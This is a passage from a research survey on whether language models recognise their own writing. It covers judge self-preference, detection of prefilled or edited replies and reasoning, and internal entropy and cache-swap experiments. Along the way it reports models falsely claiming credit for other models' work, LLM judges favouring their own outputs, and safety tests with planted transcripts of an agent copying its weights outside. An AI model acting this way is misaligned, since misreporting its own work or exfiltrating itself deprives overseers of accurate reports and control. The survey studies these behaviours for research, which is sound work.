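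Developers can also create a stronger signal deliberately. Ardoin and colleagues ran two identical copies of a model and added a different random vector to each copy's activations while it wrote. A second, more complex classifier then examined the model's activations as it read the finished texts, to identify which copy had written them. The classifier's F1 score was 99.1% with Llama 3.1 8B and about 84% to 85% with Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model. Without the added vectors, nobody could tell the two copies' texts apart. The method is a kind of watermark, because the vectors slightly change which words each copy chooses, and those words are the only evidence of which copy wrote the text.

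### Favouring its own work

Panickssery and colleagues also had the models judge the quality of the summaries, and found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all tended to prefer their own. On one of the two collections, GPT-3.5's confidence that it had written a summary correlated at 0.41 with its preference for that summary, before any special training. Training models to recognise their own texts strengthened their preference for those texts.

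In another test, the researchers told the judge who had written each summary, but sometimes swapped the names. On one collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. The swap made no clear difference for them on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on either one.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also reports that changing the stated author changes the scores that judges give to identical texts. Wataoka and colleagues argued in 2024 that judges favour text with low perplexity. A model tends to find its own text predictable, so it could favour that text without recognising it. But familiarity with the wording can't explain the effect of labels, because the wording stays the same when the label changes. A judge that favours text labelled as its own may not, however, be able to recognise its own text when it is unlabelled.

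*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests the perplexity explanation more directly, with nine open models as judges. It divides the outputs into four groups by their perplexity for each judge, and measures self-preference as a ratio, where 1 means none. In the lowest-perplexity group, the ratio was only 1.03 for health questions but still 1.48 for programming tasks, so low perplexity can't fully explain self-preference in programming. Self-preference was also stronger when the judge recognised an output as its own, reaching 1.88 on the programming tasks. This doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, since a judge might claim an output because it rates the output as good.

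Much apparent self-preference may just be bad judging. Researchers often count how often a judge votes for its own answer when the other answer is better. But a judge that finds a question difficult will sometimes pick the worse answer by mistake, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares such votes with a control group over 37,448 pairs of answers and finds that only 10.4% of the measured bias exceeds the control level. The remaining bias appeared in some tasks, including translation, following instructions and questions about language understanding.

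## Noticing that an earlier reply was altered

Wang and colleagues use the term "prefill awareness" for a model's ability to tell text that a tester planted in the assistant's turn from its own earlier output. The role marker attributes the planted text to the model. If the model still denies writing it, something else outweighed the marker, such as the text's wording, the opinion it expresses or a clash with the rest of the conversation.

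### The preference test

GPT-5 wrote 3,000 either-or questions about everyday matters, such as "Tea or coffee?", and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. They put each question to a model in seven wordings and kept it only if the model chose the same option every time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a stable preference on 652 questions and DeepSeek V3 on 346. Without this filter, the researchers couldn't distinguish a model that returns to its usual answer from one that never had a usual answer. Eight models had enough stable preferences for the test.

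If a model consistently preferred indie games to blockbusters, for example, the researchers planted an argument for blockbusters in its unfinished reasoning, in the unfinished opening of its answer, or in a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for one final answer.

For comparison, they also planted text that argued for the option the model already preferred.

In the main experiment, the tested model had written the planted text itself, in a separate conversation where the researchers told it which side to take. "Not me" is therefore correct only if "me" means the model in the present conversation. To answer correctly, the model has to distinguish what it writes when free to choose from what it writes on instruction, which is harder than recognising text by another author.

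The researchers measured detection and resistance. For detection, they asked the model afterwards whether someone had inserted any of its previous content, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. For resistance, GPT-5 judged whether the model's final position departed from the planted one. A model that starts from a planted paragraph favouring blockbusters but ends up recommending indie games has resisted, even if it never mentions the paragraph.

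When the planted text opposed its preference, Opus 4.5 disowned 34% of the planted reasoning, 35% of the openings and 9% of the earlier replies. It never disowned its genuine output, so its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on planted and genuine text) ranged from 55% for earlier replies to 68% for openings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better, disowning 89% of the planted reasoning and 66% of the openings, with a false positive rate of at most about 4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 hardly ever answered "not me".

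The wording of the question made a large difference, as did letting the model reason before answering. In a separate comparison, Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy on planted reasoning was 72% with the standard question and 96% when it could reason first. On planted earlier replies, its accuracy rose from near chance to around 70% if it could reason first or if the question explained how prefilling works and listed signs to look for. Accuracy fell in every condition when the researchers asked only whether the model had written every word of its previous turns, without mentioning tampering.

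A warning at the start of the conversation also helped, raising the detection rate by 24 to 28 percentage points. But in unaltered conversations with an earlier reply, it increased the share in which Opus abandoned its own previous answer from 1% to 12%.

### Drifting back without disowning

Across all eight models and all conditions, whether a model noticed that the planted text wasn't its own (detection) had a correlation of only 0.08 with whether it returned to its usual answer (resistance). The table shows how often Opus 4.5 did one without the other.

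| Planted text | Disowned it when asked | Resisted without disowning | Disowned without resisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 25% | 11% |
| Opening | 35% | 12% | 28% |
| Earlier reply | 9% | 28% | 4% |

When the opening of a reply is already written, the model starts partway through a sentence, and Opus usually continued the argument even when it later said that the words weren't its own. After an earlier reply, the model starts a new turn, so it can give a different answer. The follow-up question may encourage this, since a request for "one final answer" can be read as an invitation to reconsider.

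When Opus did change its answer, it often treated the planted text as its own opinion. In one conversation, the planted reply chose a manicured lawn over a wildflower garden. Opus switched to the wildflowers and gave a motive for the planted choice, saying that its first answer had "leaned toward what's conventionally valued".

The gap between resistance and detection was even clearer with serious subjects. The researchers assembled 331 questions about simple moral judgements and about statements such as "Increasing my power is the highest priority for me". With planted reasoning, Opus's resistance rose from 49% to 87%, while its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67% to 53%. In one case, the planted reply condemned a person for waking a niece for school. Opus reversed the verdict and blamed its first response on overthinking. It described the planted text as someone else's in almost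 none of the 493 continuations in which it resisted. Resistance alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has noticed that it didn't write the text, because a model with a strong enough opinion will return to that opinion anyway.

Similarly, a model can correct a bad step in altered reasoning without any view about who wrote it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) disrupted the reasoning of open models on mathematics, science and logic problems and found that they generally recovered, though less well when the disruption came early. Larger models recovered more reliably than smaller ones. But according to *Process or Result?* (2025), altering the end of a chain of thought can lead a model to ignore the correct steps before it.

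### Style and preference

To separate the effect of style from that of opinion, Wang and colleagues had other models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2, rewrite the planted texts. The rewrites changed only the phrasing, not the arguments or the side taken.

For Opus 4.5, the stylistic rewriting multiplied the odds of a "not me" answer by about 4.7, enough to raise a detection rate from 20% to 54%. Arguing against the model's preference instead of for it multiplied the odds by only 1.7, which would raise 20% to 30%. Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar pattern. For Gemini 3 Flash, style had no measurable effect, while the change of opinion multiplied the odds by 3.7. The larger effect of style therefore seems to be specific to the Claude models in this test.

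In all eight models, opposing the model's preference multiplied the odds of resistance by between 6.5 and 32, while the rewriting had little consistent effect. Part of this difference comes from how resistance is measured. If the planted text already argues for the model's preferred answer, returning to that answer doesn't count as resistance, so far fewer replies can qualify. Questions that had failed the stability filter provide better evidence. The more consistently Opus had answered one of these questions beforehand, the more often it resisted, but its detection rate stayed flat.

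Models also differed in how often they disowned planted text in absurd styles. When the text was in pirate dialect, Sonnet 4.5 disowned 99.7% of it, Opus 4.5 93% and Gemini 3 Flash 55%. DeepSeek V3 disowned none of 2,076 pirate texts, and Qwen3-coder almost none. Either these two models treat any text with the assistant marker as their own, or they read the pirate dialect as a role they had agreed to play. A model may also accept one absurd style and disown another. Gemma 3 27B disowned 1% of texts written in capitals with rows of exclamation marks, but 96% of texts in a cutesy internet style with stutters and "uwu".

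At the other extreme, the writer of the planted text received five of the model's genuine answers to imitate. Opus's detection rates dropped from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0%, and from 9% to 0%. Sonnet's rate for planted reasoning dropped from 89% to 4%. The formula for recognising one's own text predicts this result when two sources write alike. The imitations still argued for the wrong option, so the models in the main experiment had mostly been reacting to how the instructed copy wrote.

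### Longer transcripts

Safety testers mostly use prefilling for longer and less innocent material. In one kind of test, they give a model the history of an agent that has been misbehaving, for instance by copying its own weights to an outside server, and check whether the model continues the misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues used 500 synthetic histories, which one model wrote and revised until another judged them realistic. After the tested model had continued a history, they asked it whether it had generated the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" in 88% of cases.

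That number is hard to interpret because every history in the test was planted, so a model that always said "not me" would have scored 100%. The test had no control set of histories in which Opus itself had seriously misbehaved, and such histories are difficult to obtain. Without them, we can't tell how often Opus would disown its own misconduct. It might be recognising text it didn't write, or it might be denying anything that conflicts with its idea of how it behaves.

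*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested ten open models on harmful replies that a planted opening had led them to write. On average, the models claimed to have intended 25.3% of these replies, and none could reliably recognise that the planted opening had produced them. When the researchers removed the models' internal direction for refusal, the models claimed to have intended planted and natural replies at almost the same rate. The models may therefore have disowned many of the planted replies because they disapproved of the content, rather than because they noticed the planting. Their answers also differed qualitatively depending on whether the question was about their own intention or about outside tampering.

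Harmless transcripts allow a proper control because a model can judge both its own transcripts and other models'. Wang and colleagues collected 17,835 such transcripts from six models. Some came from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an agent fixes bugs in real software. The others came from Petri, a tool in which one model plays the user and another responds, and covered either agent tasks or ordinary chat. The table gives balanced accuracy for five of the models when they were simply asked whether they had generated the earlier messages or someone had inserted them.

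| Model | Software tasks | Agent tasks | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 50% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 73% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 53% | 50% |

Opus 4.5 was good at software and close to guessing on chat, and GPT-5.2 showed the reverse. This is evidence against a general ability to recognise one's own work, which should carry over at least roughly from one kind of transcript to another. Asking Opus 4.5 to reason first reduced its score on software tasks from 80% to 52%, although reasoning first had helped it a lot in the preference test.

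In some answers, the models seem to have been claiming credit for success rather than identifying their own work. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim a software transcript if the fix had worked. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, it falsely claimed the work and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." A model that does this will look accurate if its own transcripts are the successful ones, but worse than chance if a stronger model wrote the others.

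Claude Opus 4.6 had the opposite habit on software tasks. It answered "not me" almost every time, even to most of its own successful work. This isn't simply blindness to the difference, because its balanced accuracy rose from 54% to 86% when the question explained prefilling and listed the signs of it. The plain question may have set it looking for any reason to doubt, while the detailed one gave it a standard to apply. (That is a guess. The experiment measured the effect of the wording and not why it occurred.)

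A software fault provided another cue. The tests ran in Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute. When Inspect reloaded messages written by GPT-5.2, it could attach an identifier tag. The transcript viewer didn't show this tag to human readers, but the models received it as part of the text. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tag as proof that the messages weren't its own, reasoning that it wouldn't insert tracking data into a reply. Its conclusion was correct in such cases, but the tag effectively labelled the messages for it. Removing the tags changed its rate of attribution on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points.

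### When nobody asks

These detection rates all come from asking models about authorship. To see what models do when they aren't asked, the researchers took 198 existing conversations, replaced one of the assistant's replies in most versions, and told 14 models to continue the conversations naturally. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned tampering, each in fewer than 1% of its continuations.

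Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes detected an altered reply when asked about it, but didn't mention the change when it only had to continue the conversation. In a conversation about a Holocaust denier, the researchers replaced a reply with an unrelated passage about a programming tool called LangChain. Asked directly, the model put the probability of tampering at 100%. When told only to continue, it offered advice about the user's anger and didn't mention the LangChain reply. In another conversation, it identified a formal, heavily structured reply as not its own when asked, but adopted the same formal style when told to continue.

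Opus 4.5 did object in one conversation where the planted replies had it boasting of committing fraud. It told the user that these were "not things I would actually say". It objected to the content of the replies, so general knowledge of its own character would have been enough.

*Prefill awareness*, an earlier forum report by four of the same researchers (Africa, Souly and colleagues), described the ability as inconsistent across models and datasets, shallow, and rarely spontaneous. The later study adds many more measurements and gives little reason to change that description, though Sonnet's 89% shows the ability can be strong in a particular setting. The newest models in the later study are Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, so its figures may well understate what models released later in 2026 can do.

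### Altered reasoning

Developers sometimes edit a model's chain of thought, for example to remove an unsafe step, and researchers do it to test whether the written reasoning affects the answer. In late 2025, Cywiński and colleagues edited the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on mathematics problems. The models rarely remarked on the edits, though they were more likely to notice edits that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

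Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* with four open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a reasoning version of Qwen3 235B. They altered half of the chains of thought. The models performed at chance when they weren't warned that anything might have changed, and only modestly better when they were, often not by a statistically significant amount.

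The alterations were large. One removed the second half of the reasoning, yet most detection results on two of the three question sets were no better than chance. Another replaced the model's whole chain of thought with a different model's attempt at the same problem, and the results were similar.

In a further test, the researchers told the models that one step had changed and how, then asked which step it was. The models found a paraphrased or deleted step only a few percent of the time. They did much better at finding an inserted step that had nothing to do with the problem, with accuracy ranging from 42.5% for GPT-OSS to 89.5% for Qwen. When the inserted step was on topic but didn't follow from the rest, accuracy at detecting that something had changed fell well below chance. The models could apparently spot an irrelevant remark but were poor at recognising which sentences they would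 have written.

These results look very different from Sonnet 4.5's 89%, and the two tests differ in almost every respect. Napa and colleagues used hard exam questions, where any competent chain of thought contains much the same steps, so there are fewer stylistic clues. Nobody can prefill the hidden reasoning of the commercial models they thought most likely to succeed. Wang and colleagues got around this by placing the "reasoning" in the visible reply, where it doesn't usually appear.

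### Recognising itself or spotting something odd

As with the edited stories, a model may detect planted text only because it clashes with its surroundings. To show self-recognition, a test needs a comparison that separates a model's ability to recognise its own writing from its ability to notice text that doesn't fit.

Napa and colleagues gave four models altered and unaltered reasoning by a different model on the same problems, and compared how accurately each model detected the changes with its accuracy on its own reasoning. A model that could recognise its own habits should have found changes to its own reasoning easier to detect. None of the four showed a significant difference, and GPT-OSS and Kimi scored slightly higher on the other model's reasoning. The researchers take this as strong evidence that models detect changes through a general sense of what looks abnormal. That may be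 a little too strong, because models that are near chance on both kinds of reasoning have little room to show an advantage on one of them.

The test with 198 conversations supports the same conclusion, because some models could detect a replaced reply in conversations they hadn't written. The original replies came from public datasets, and the models had to judge whether one reply came from the same source as the others. Opus 4.6 ranked a replaced reply as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did so about 75% of the time. It made little difference which model had supplied the replacement.

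The preference test leaves more room for self-recognition, because the same model wrote both the genuine and planted texts and the differences in style could be small. To investigate this, Wang and colleagues let Opus 4.5 explain its answers and had another model sort 2,322 explanations by the evidence Opus cited. For planted openings, Opus mentioned a voice unlike its own in 77% of explanations, and claims it said it wouldn't make, such as having tastes or sensations, in 57%. For planted reasoning, it mentioned an odd structure in 97% of explanations, chiefly the visible block of thinking. For earlier replies, it mentioned a contradiction between that reply and the final answer in half of the explanations.

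Opus appeals to self-knowledge in its explanations, but these may not describe what determined its answers. Its genuine responses in the planted-reasoning condition, as the study prints them, also begin with a visible block of thinking, yet it disowned few of them. And when it freely chose a ceramic mug over a glass tumbler, one of its reasons was "the way it feels in your hands", the sort of sensation it cited elsewhere as proof of tampering. Opus must have been responding to some other difference that its explanations left out.

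Showing the same preference conversations to other models would be a direct way to narrow this down, but the preference test didn't include this comparison. If Gemini could pick out the planted passages in Opus's conversations as well as Opus could, Opus would have no special knowledge of its own style. Answers alone also can't show whether a model also checks planted words against its own earlier internal states. Lindsey found some evidence of this ability by altering those states directly.

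## Stored intentions: evidence from inside the model

If a tester puts "bread" into a model's reply and the model later calls it an accident, the model has judged that it wouldn't have said "bread". Lindsey describes two ways it could do this. It could work out afresh from the conversation what it would have said, or it could use traces of its original prediction that remain in the KV cache. In an ordinary conversation, both methods should give much the same answer, because the text determines the cache. To tell which one the model uses, a researcher has to change the cache without changing the text.

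### A forced word

Lindsey gave Claude models a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey then filled in the answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically said it was an accident.

In a second version, the conversation contained exactly the same tokens, but Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to the residual stream at the tokens of the sentence. To make the vector, Lindsey recorded the model's activations when it was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for a hundred other words. With this vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often.

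Lindsey tested 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, adding the word's vector at various layers and strengths, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each response disowned the word. Adding the vector for a different random word didn't have the same effect, so the change wasn't due to general interference. Adding the "bread" vector at the user's follow-up question didn't have the effect either, though it should have if the vector merely made the model more likely to defend the word. Lindsey also measured how well the model could still copy out the sentence, to check that the vector hadn't overwritten the text.

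When Claude accepted a forced word, it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. It gave its reason confidently in one conversation, but in the "bread" conversation it began to explain, recognised that the explanation was bizarre and backed away. Whether Claude accepted the word depended on its earlier internal states, but its explanations didn't describe those states accurately.

Those states may not amount to an intention. Lindsey added the vector while the model was reading the sentence, so the model may have processed the sentence as if it were related to bread. "Bread" would then be a natural answer even if the model ignored its earlier prediction and worked out a new one. When Lindsey let the models answer freely with a vector in place, they often named the injected word. In that sense, Claude may have been right to accept "bread", because the altered network might well have said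 it.

Claude Opus 4.1 was best at naming the injected word when the vector went in about two-thirds of the way through the network. Injecting the vector at that layer didn't make Claude accept a forced word, which worked best slightly past the middle. This counts against the explanation that Claude judges the forced word by working out what it would say now, because the same layer should then have worked for both. Lindsey suggests that the network has a separate mechanism for checking a reply against earlier predictions. For instance, some attention heads might match a query representing the word in the reply with a key representing the word the network had predicted.

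kindgracekind, a blogger, raises a broader objection, which is that the injected states might change how the model reports on its reply without playing any part in how it normally produces or judges one. The experiment can't exclude this, since no model encounters injected vectors in ordinary use. kindgracekind would prefer tests that leave the network alone, such as adding a few spaces before a finished text to see whether the model becomes worse at detecting planted words. That probably wouldn't reveal much. The network would process the shifted text from the beginning and make new predictions, which would fit the words about as well as the old ones did.

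The comparison between models is less convincing than the result for Opus 4.1. For each model, Lindsey tried many combinations of layer and strength and reported the largest drop in apologies, compared with whichever control had the lower rate. Opus 4 and 4.1 had the largest drops, and many other models had smaller ones. Some of the small drops may be noise, because the best of many combinations will usually look better than the control even if the vector does nothing.

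### How sure a model is when it reads its own text

A model might also react to its own text without being asked about it. G. and Lindsey looked for such a reaction in the entropy of the model's predictions,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. If a model gives "Blue" 60%, "Red" 30% and "Green" 10%, its entropy is 0.90 nats. If it gives them 98%, 1% and 1%, its entropy is only 0.11 nats.

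Five chat models, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families, answered the same 20 questions, such as "How do airplanes stay in the sky?" Each model then read all five sets of answers, and the researchers averaged its entropy over the tokens. Every model had the lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers were just the most predictable, the other four models would have had their lowest entropy on Llama's answers too. If authorship made no difference and the five results were independent, the chance of all five coming out this way would be about 1 in 3,000.

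The effect grows with model size. Models of about 2 billion parameters had roughly the same entropy on their own text as on other models' text, or slightly more. Larger models had lower entropy on their own text, and the gap widened from about 8 billion parameters to 30 billion and then to 70 billion, where it was the 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token mentioned earlier. A gap of that size is equivalent to having 10% to 50% more equally likely options for each token in another model's text than in the model's own.

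G. and Lindsey presented the same answers to Llama 3.1 70B in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn, and without chat markers. The model's entropy was lowest on its own text in all three formats, but the gap between its own text and other text was widest in the assistant's turn. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B did not show this lower entropy on the chat version's text, so post-training must have produced the effect.

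Giving the models a persona didn't remove the effect. When the researchers told all five to be pirates, or all five to be scientists, each still had the lowest entropy on the text it had written in that persona. They also had Llama write under eight personas and read each set of texts under all eight. Its entropy was lowest when the reader and writer had the same persona, and lowest of all when both were the ordinary Assistant. Llama wrote all of these texts, so the effect depends partly on whether the text suits the persona the model is playing, and not only on which model wrote it.

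G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition. The word "recognition" may be too strong, because the measurement shows only that the model predicts better-fitting text more confidently, not that it represents having written the text.

### Surprise

Part of the effect seems to come from how predictable the preceding words were. The surprise of a token is $S = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the token before seeing it. In the colour example, "Blue" has a surprise of 0.51 nats and "Green" has 2.30. At a sampling temperature of 1, the average surprise equals the entropy, which is 0.90 nats here.

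To measure how surprise affects the next prediction, G. and Lindsey took a fixed context and appended a single token. They repeated this with tokens ranging from the model's first choice to quite unlikely ones, and recorded the new entropy $H'$ each time. The relative change in entropy, $\Delta H/H = (H'-H)/H$, followed roughly a straight line:

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\cdot\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta$$

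The fraction on the right is the token's excess surprise, which is how much its surprise exceeded the expected average, relative to $H$. The coefficient $a$ is how strongly the model reacts to excess surprise, and $\beta$ is the change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

Suppose that $a$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0 (these values are invented). The entropy of the next prediction is then 31% higher after "Green", whose excess surprise is about 1.56, and 9% lower after "Blue". If $\beta$ is −0.3 instead, the entropy hardly changes after "Green" and drops by 39% after "Blue".

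The researchers fitted the equation to the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B at the start of a reply, and to both the chat and base versions reading web text. The value of $a$ was similar in all three cases, but $\beta$ was close to zero for web text and strongly negative in the chat. In a chat, the model's entropy therefore falls even when the words are no more predictable than expected. This might be partly because the chat measurements come from the start of a reply, where the first word often settles what kind of answer will follow. Entropy could drop sharply there and more slowly later.

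The equation suggests how a model could react to its own text without judging who wrote it. Its entropy stays low on its own text because the words are seldom more surprising than expected, and rises on another model's text, where they more often are. But any text would keep entropy low if it were predictable enough. Even the base model's entropy fell as it continued web text at a low temperature, though it stayed about level at a temperature of 1.

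To test whether the network uses a measure of surprise, G. and Lindsey averaged its internal vectors for tokens at each level of surprise, then pushed its activations towards these averages. Pushing towards high surprise raised the entropy of the output, and pushing towards low surprise lowered it. The network also represents its own entropy, but pushing along that direction changed the output by only a few hundredths of a nat. This representation is easy to find but seems to have little influence on how sure the model is.

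The network also represents surprise and entropy differently when it reads its own replies than when it reads another model's. The researchers replaced its replies with those of Qwen 2.5 3B, keeping the model and chat format the same, and the directions for these quantities in the two cases were nearly at right angles. This difference could be an internal marker of authorship, but Qwen 2.5 3B is a much smaller model, so it might also reflect the quality or style of the replies.

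### Settling on a topic before the first word

A model may be confident of its reply partly because few replies were likely from the start. G. and Lindsey gave Llama 3.1 70B eight vague requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting." They sampled 50 replies to each request from both the chat version and the base model. For every request, the chat version's replies covered fewer topics, and its most common topic came up more often than the base model's did.

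The researchers describe this as a commitment to a topic before the first word. The counts alone show only that the request and the weights nearly determine the topic, much as they do when GPT-4o almost always gives 7 as its random number from 1 to 10. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a higher standard for a plan. A state inside the model must cause it to write a particular word or concept later, and also to write a context that fits it. Claude's planned rhyme "fight" meets this standard, because changing it also changed the word before it.

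If the model settles on a topic in advance, an opening about a different topic should disrupt it. To test this, G. and Lindsey paired each vague request with a specific one, in this case "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting." They took the first few words of the model's answer to the specific request, "Haggis is", and put them at the start of its reply to the vague one. For comparison, they also put them back after the specific request. The model had written the words in both cases, so someone else's style couldn't explain a difference.

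The chat version's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher after the vague request in all eight domains. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because the planted words narrowed down a reply that could otherwise have been about anything. (One sentence in the paper reverses the two results. The figure, its caption and the paper's discussion all agree on the version given here.)

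A planted opening therefore leaves the chat model less certain for some time afterwards. But the vague request also gives less guidance on how to continue the reply, which could make the model less certain even if it had never settled on another food. The base model's opposite result makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the two versions may use a request differently.

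### Swapping the request in the cache

Next, the researchers had Llama 3.1 70B judge its own replies. They told the model there was a 50% chance that the beginning of its reply had been written in advance, and asked it to answer the question, analyse its answer, and end with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

To find out what the verdict depended on, G. and Lindsey changed the cache while the model was working. The paired requests had the same number of tokens, so the keys and values for one could replace those for the other position by position. In the first direction, they tried to make the model overlook a real prefill:

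1. The user asks the model to think of a food, and the researchers plant "Haggis is" at the start of the reply. The model completes the answer.
2. In a separate run, the network processes the request to describe haggis and stores its keys and values.
3. The researchers overwrite the cached entries for the user's message with the entries from the separate run. They leave the entries for the reply alone.
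4. The model continues with its analysis and gives a verdict.

They did this in the five domains where a short prefill reliably triggered detection. Without the swap, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict ranged from 0.56 to 0.99. With it, the probability fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 for the question about a chemical element.

The researchers also tried the reverse, making the model label a reply it had written freely as prefilled. The model chose its own food, wrote about it and normally labelled the reply "not prefilled". When the researchers replaced the entries for the vague request with those for the haggis request, the model labelled its own answer prefilled. The swap had this effect in all eight domains for at least one of the timings tried, and in five at the earliest timing. Because success at any timing counted, the eight out of eight is weaker evidence than it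 looks.

The swap could work even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, just before it started the analysis. The model must therefore have compared the reply with the user's message during the analysis, rather than settling its verdict while writing the answer.

This also suggests that the verdict has a different basis from the entropy effect, which builds up as the model reads each token. G. and Lindsey tested this more directly by splitting the influence of the swapped entries into a part along the directions that represent surprise and entropy, and a part containing everything else. Adding only the first part did not change the verdict, while adding only the second had the full effect of the swap.

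Such a separation would explain why Llama 3 8B's claims of authorship had little or no relation to perplexity in Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments. If explicit reports don't draw on the network's measure of surprise, a model can react to its own text in its predictions and still answer badly when asked who wrote it.

G. and Lindsey interpret the swapped entries as a stored intention, which the model compares with its reply. But the entries also contain the user's request. After the swap, the model may read the conversation as if the user had asked about haggis, so a reply that begins "Haggis is" looks normal and a reply about pizza looks tampered with. A careful reader with no memory of any intention would reach the same verdicts. A useful control would be to change the user's message in the text and have the network process the whole conversation again. If the verdicts changed in the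 same way, the swap would provide no evidence of an intention beyond the request.

The unaltered conversations are harder to explain without reference to the model's own tendencies. Haggis is a good answer to a request for an interesting food, yet the model usually detected the planted opening. It may have judged that it would have chosen a different food, but the detection doesn't show whether it looked that choice up in the cache or worked it out again. Its written analysis isn't a reliable guide either. In one printed example, the planted text was about a deep, rich blue, and the model explained its verdict by saying that a phrase was more elaborate than its usual language.

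### Remembered or worked out again

Other experiments show that models can rely on a stored conclusion even when it contradicts the text it came from. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, gave models a rule that an order can be cancelled only if its status is "pending", followed by the status of a particular order. Li then changed the cached keys and values for the status itself, but left the entries for all later tokens as they were. The models' decisions didn't change, because the models had already worked out the conclusion while reading and stored it mainly at later punctuation marks and line breaks.

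Moving the entries at eight of these later positions from one conversation to another transferred 74% to 79% of the change in the decision, compared with at most 3.5% for eight random positions. When Li planted the entries for the opposite conclusion, the model followed them even though the status in its context contradicted them. The main findings held for models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

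Written reasoning reversed this pattern. When an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model could reason before deciding, it went back to the status, and changing the entries for the status was enough to change the decision. Llama may have gone back to the request in the same way before giving its prefill verdicts, because it wrote an analysis first. In Lindsey's experiment, Claude had less opportunity to work anything out again, because its first few words usually showed whether it accepted the forced word.

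A model may also store a plan that it doesn't use. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied rhyming couplets in 14 models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. If the first line ended in "fright", a simple probe could often predict the second line's final word from the network's state at the line break. The probe worked best in the larger models.

To see whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the internal state at the line break with one from a version of the line that ended in "fear". The new line then rhymed with the replacement word in 67% of samples with Gemma 3 27B, but in only 2% with Llama 3.1 70B. Replacing the state at the rhyme word produced the new rhyme in 75% of Llama's samples, so Llama was using the state at that word while it wrote the new line. Gemma 3 27B was the only one of the 14 models that clearly relied on the plan at the line break,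 though the test used just five pairs of prompts.

Llama 3.1 70B is also the model in the cache-swapping experiment. If it goes back to the rhyme word even when its state at the line break contains a usable plan, it might also go back to the user's request when judging a reply. Rhyming and judging authorship are different tasks, so this is only a reason for caution. The Llama result is also weak evidence about Claude, whose planned rhymes do influence what it writes.

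There may be no sharp boundary between remembering something and working it out again. Lindsey points out that attention can draw on anything from an early representation of the words to a late representation of the intended answer. A model might retrieve a partial result, such as the fact that the sentence is about time, and finish the calculation at the later token. The best evidence for a stored intention would come from changing only the states that represent the intended answer while leaving those for the request intact. Li's planted conclusions come close to this for decisions about orders, but neither Lindsey nor G. and Lindsey separated the two kinds of state as cleanly.

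Both teams used a narrow range of tests. Lindsey used one way of asking for a word and one follow-up question, and tested no model newer than Claude Opus 4.1. G. and Lindsey used simple questions and models that, as they acknowledge, were well behind the frontier in May 2026. They didn't test agents, whose contexts mix the model's own text with files, search results and the output of other programs.

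### Why the same models can't keep a random secret

A request can nearly determine one choice and leave another open. This may reconcile stored intentions with the guessing games, in which models failed to stick to what they claimed to have chosen. For example, a model might give pizza a probability of 95% when asked to think of a food, but give each of ten numbers a probability of 10% when asked to think of a number. Rereading the request recreates the tendency towards pizza, but it can't recover a particular number from an even spread.

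A tester could measure how settled a choice is by copying the conversation and asking for the answer in both copies. If the model gives option $i$ a probability of $p_i$, the two answers agree with probability

$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

This is about 90% for the food and 10% for the number. A model can also have a partial intention between these extremes, which makes some answers more likely than others without settling on one. A high rate of agreement still wouldn't prove that the model had stored a decision, because it could have worked out the same favourite twice.

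*Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (2025) makes a similar distinction, using a game of rock, paper, scissors in which the model says it has made its choice. It defines a "thought" as hidden information that influences the model's output and doesn't follow deterministically from the visible input. A strong tendency towards pizza doesn't qualify, because it follows from the request. The "bread" vector and the swapped cache entries fit the definition, but only because researchers put them there. *Latent Introspection* (2026) likewise removes its injected vector before asking the model about it, so any detection must rely on the cache.

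The theorem by Baldelli and colleagues also doesn't rule out an intention that the model can recreate from the conversation. A random choice lasts too, once it is in the text. When Shkolnikov had the program sample one of ten options and put the result in the context, the model's later preference matched that option in about 99% of branches.

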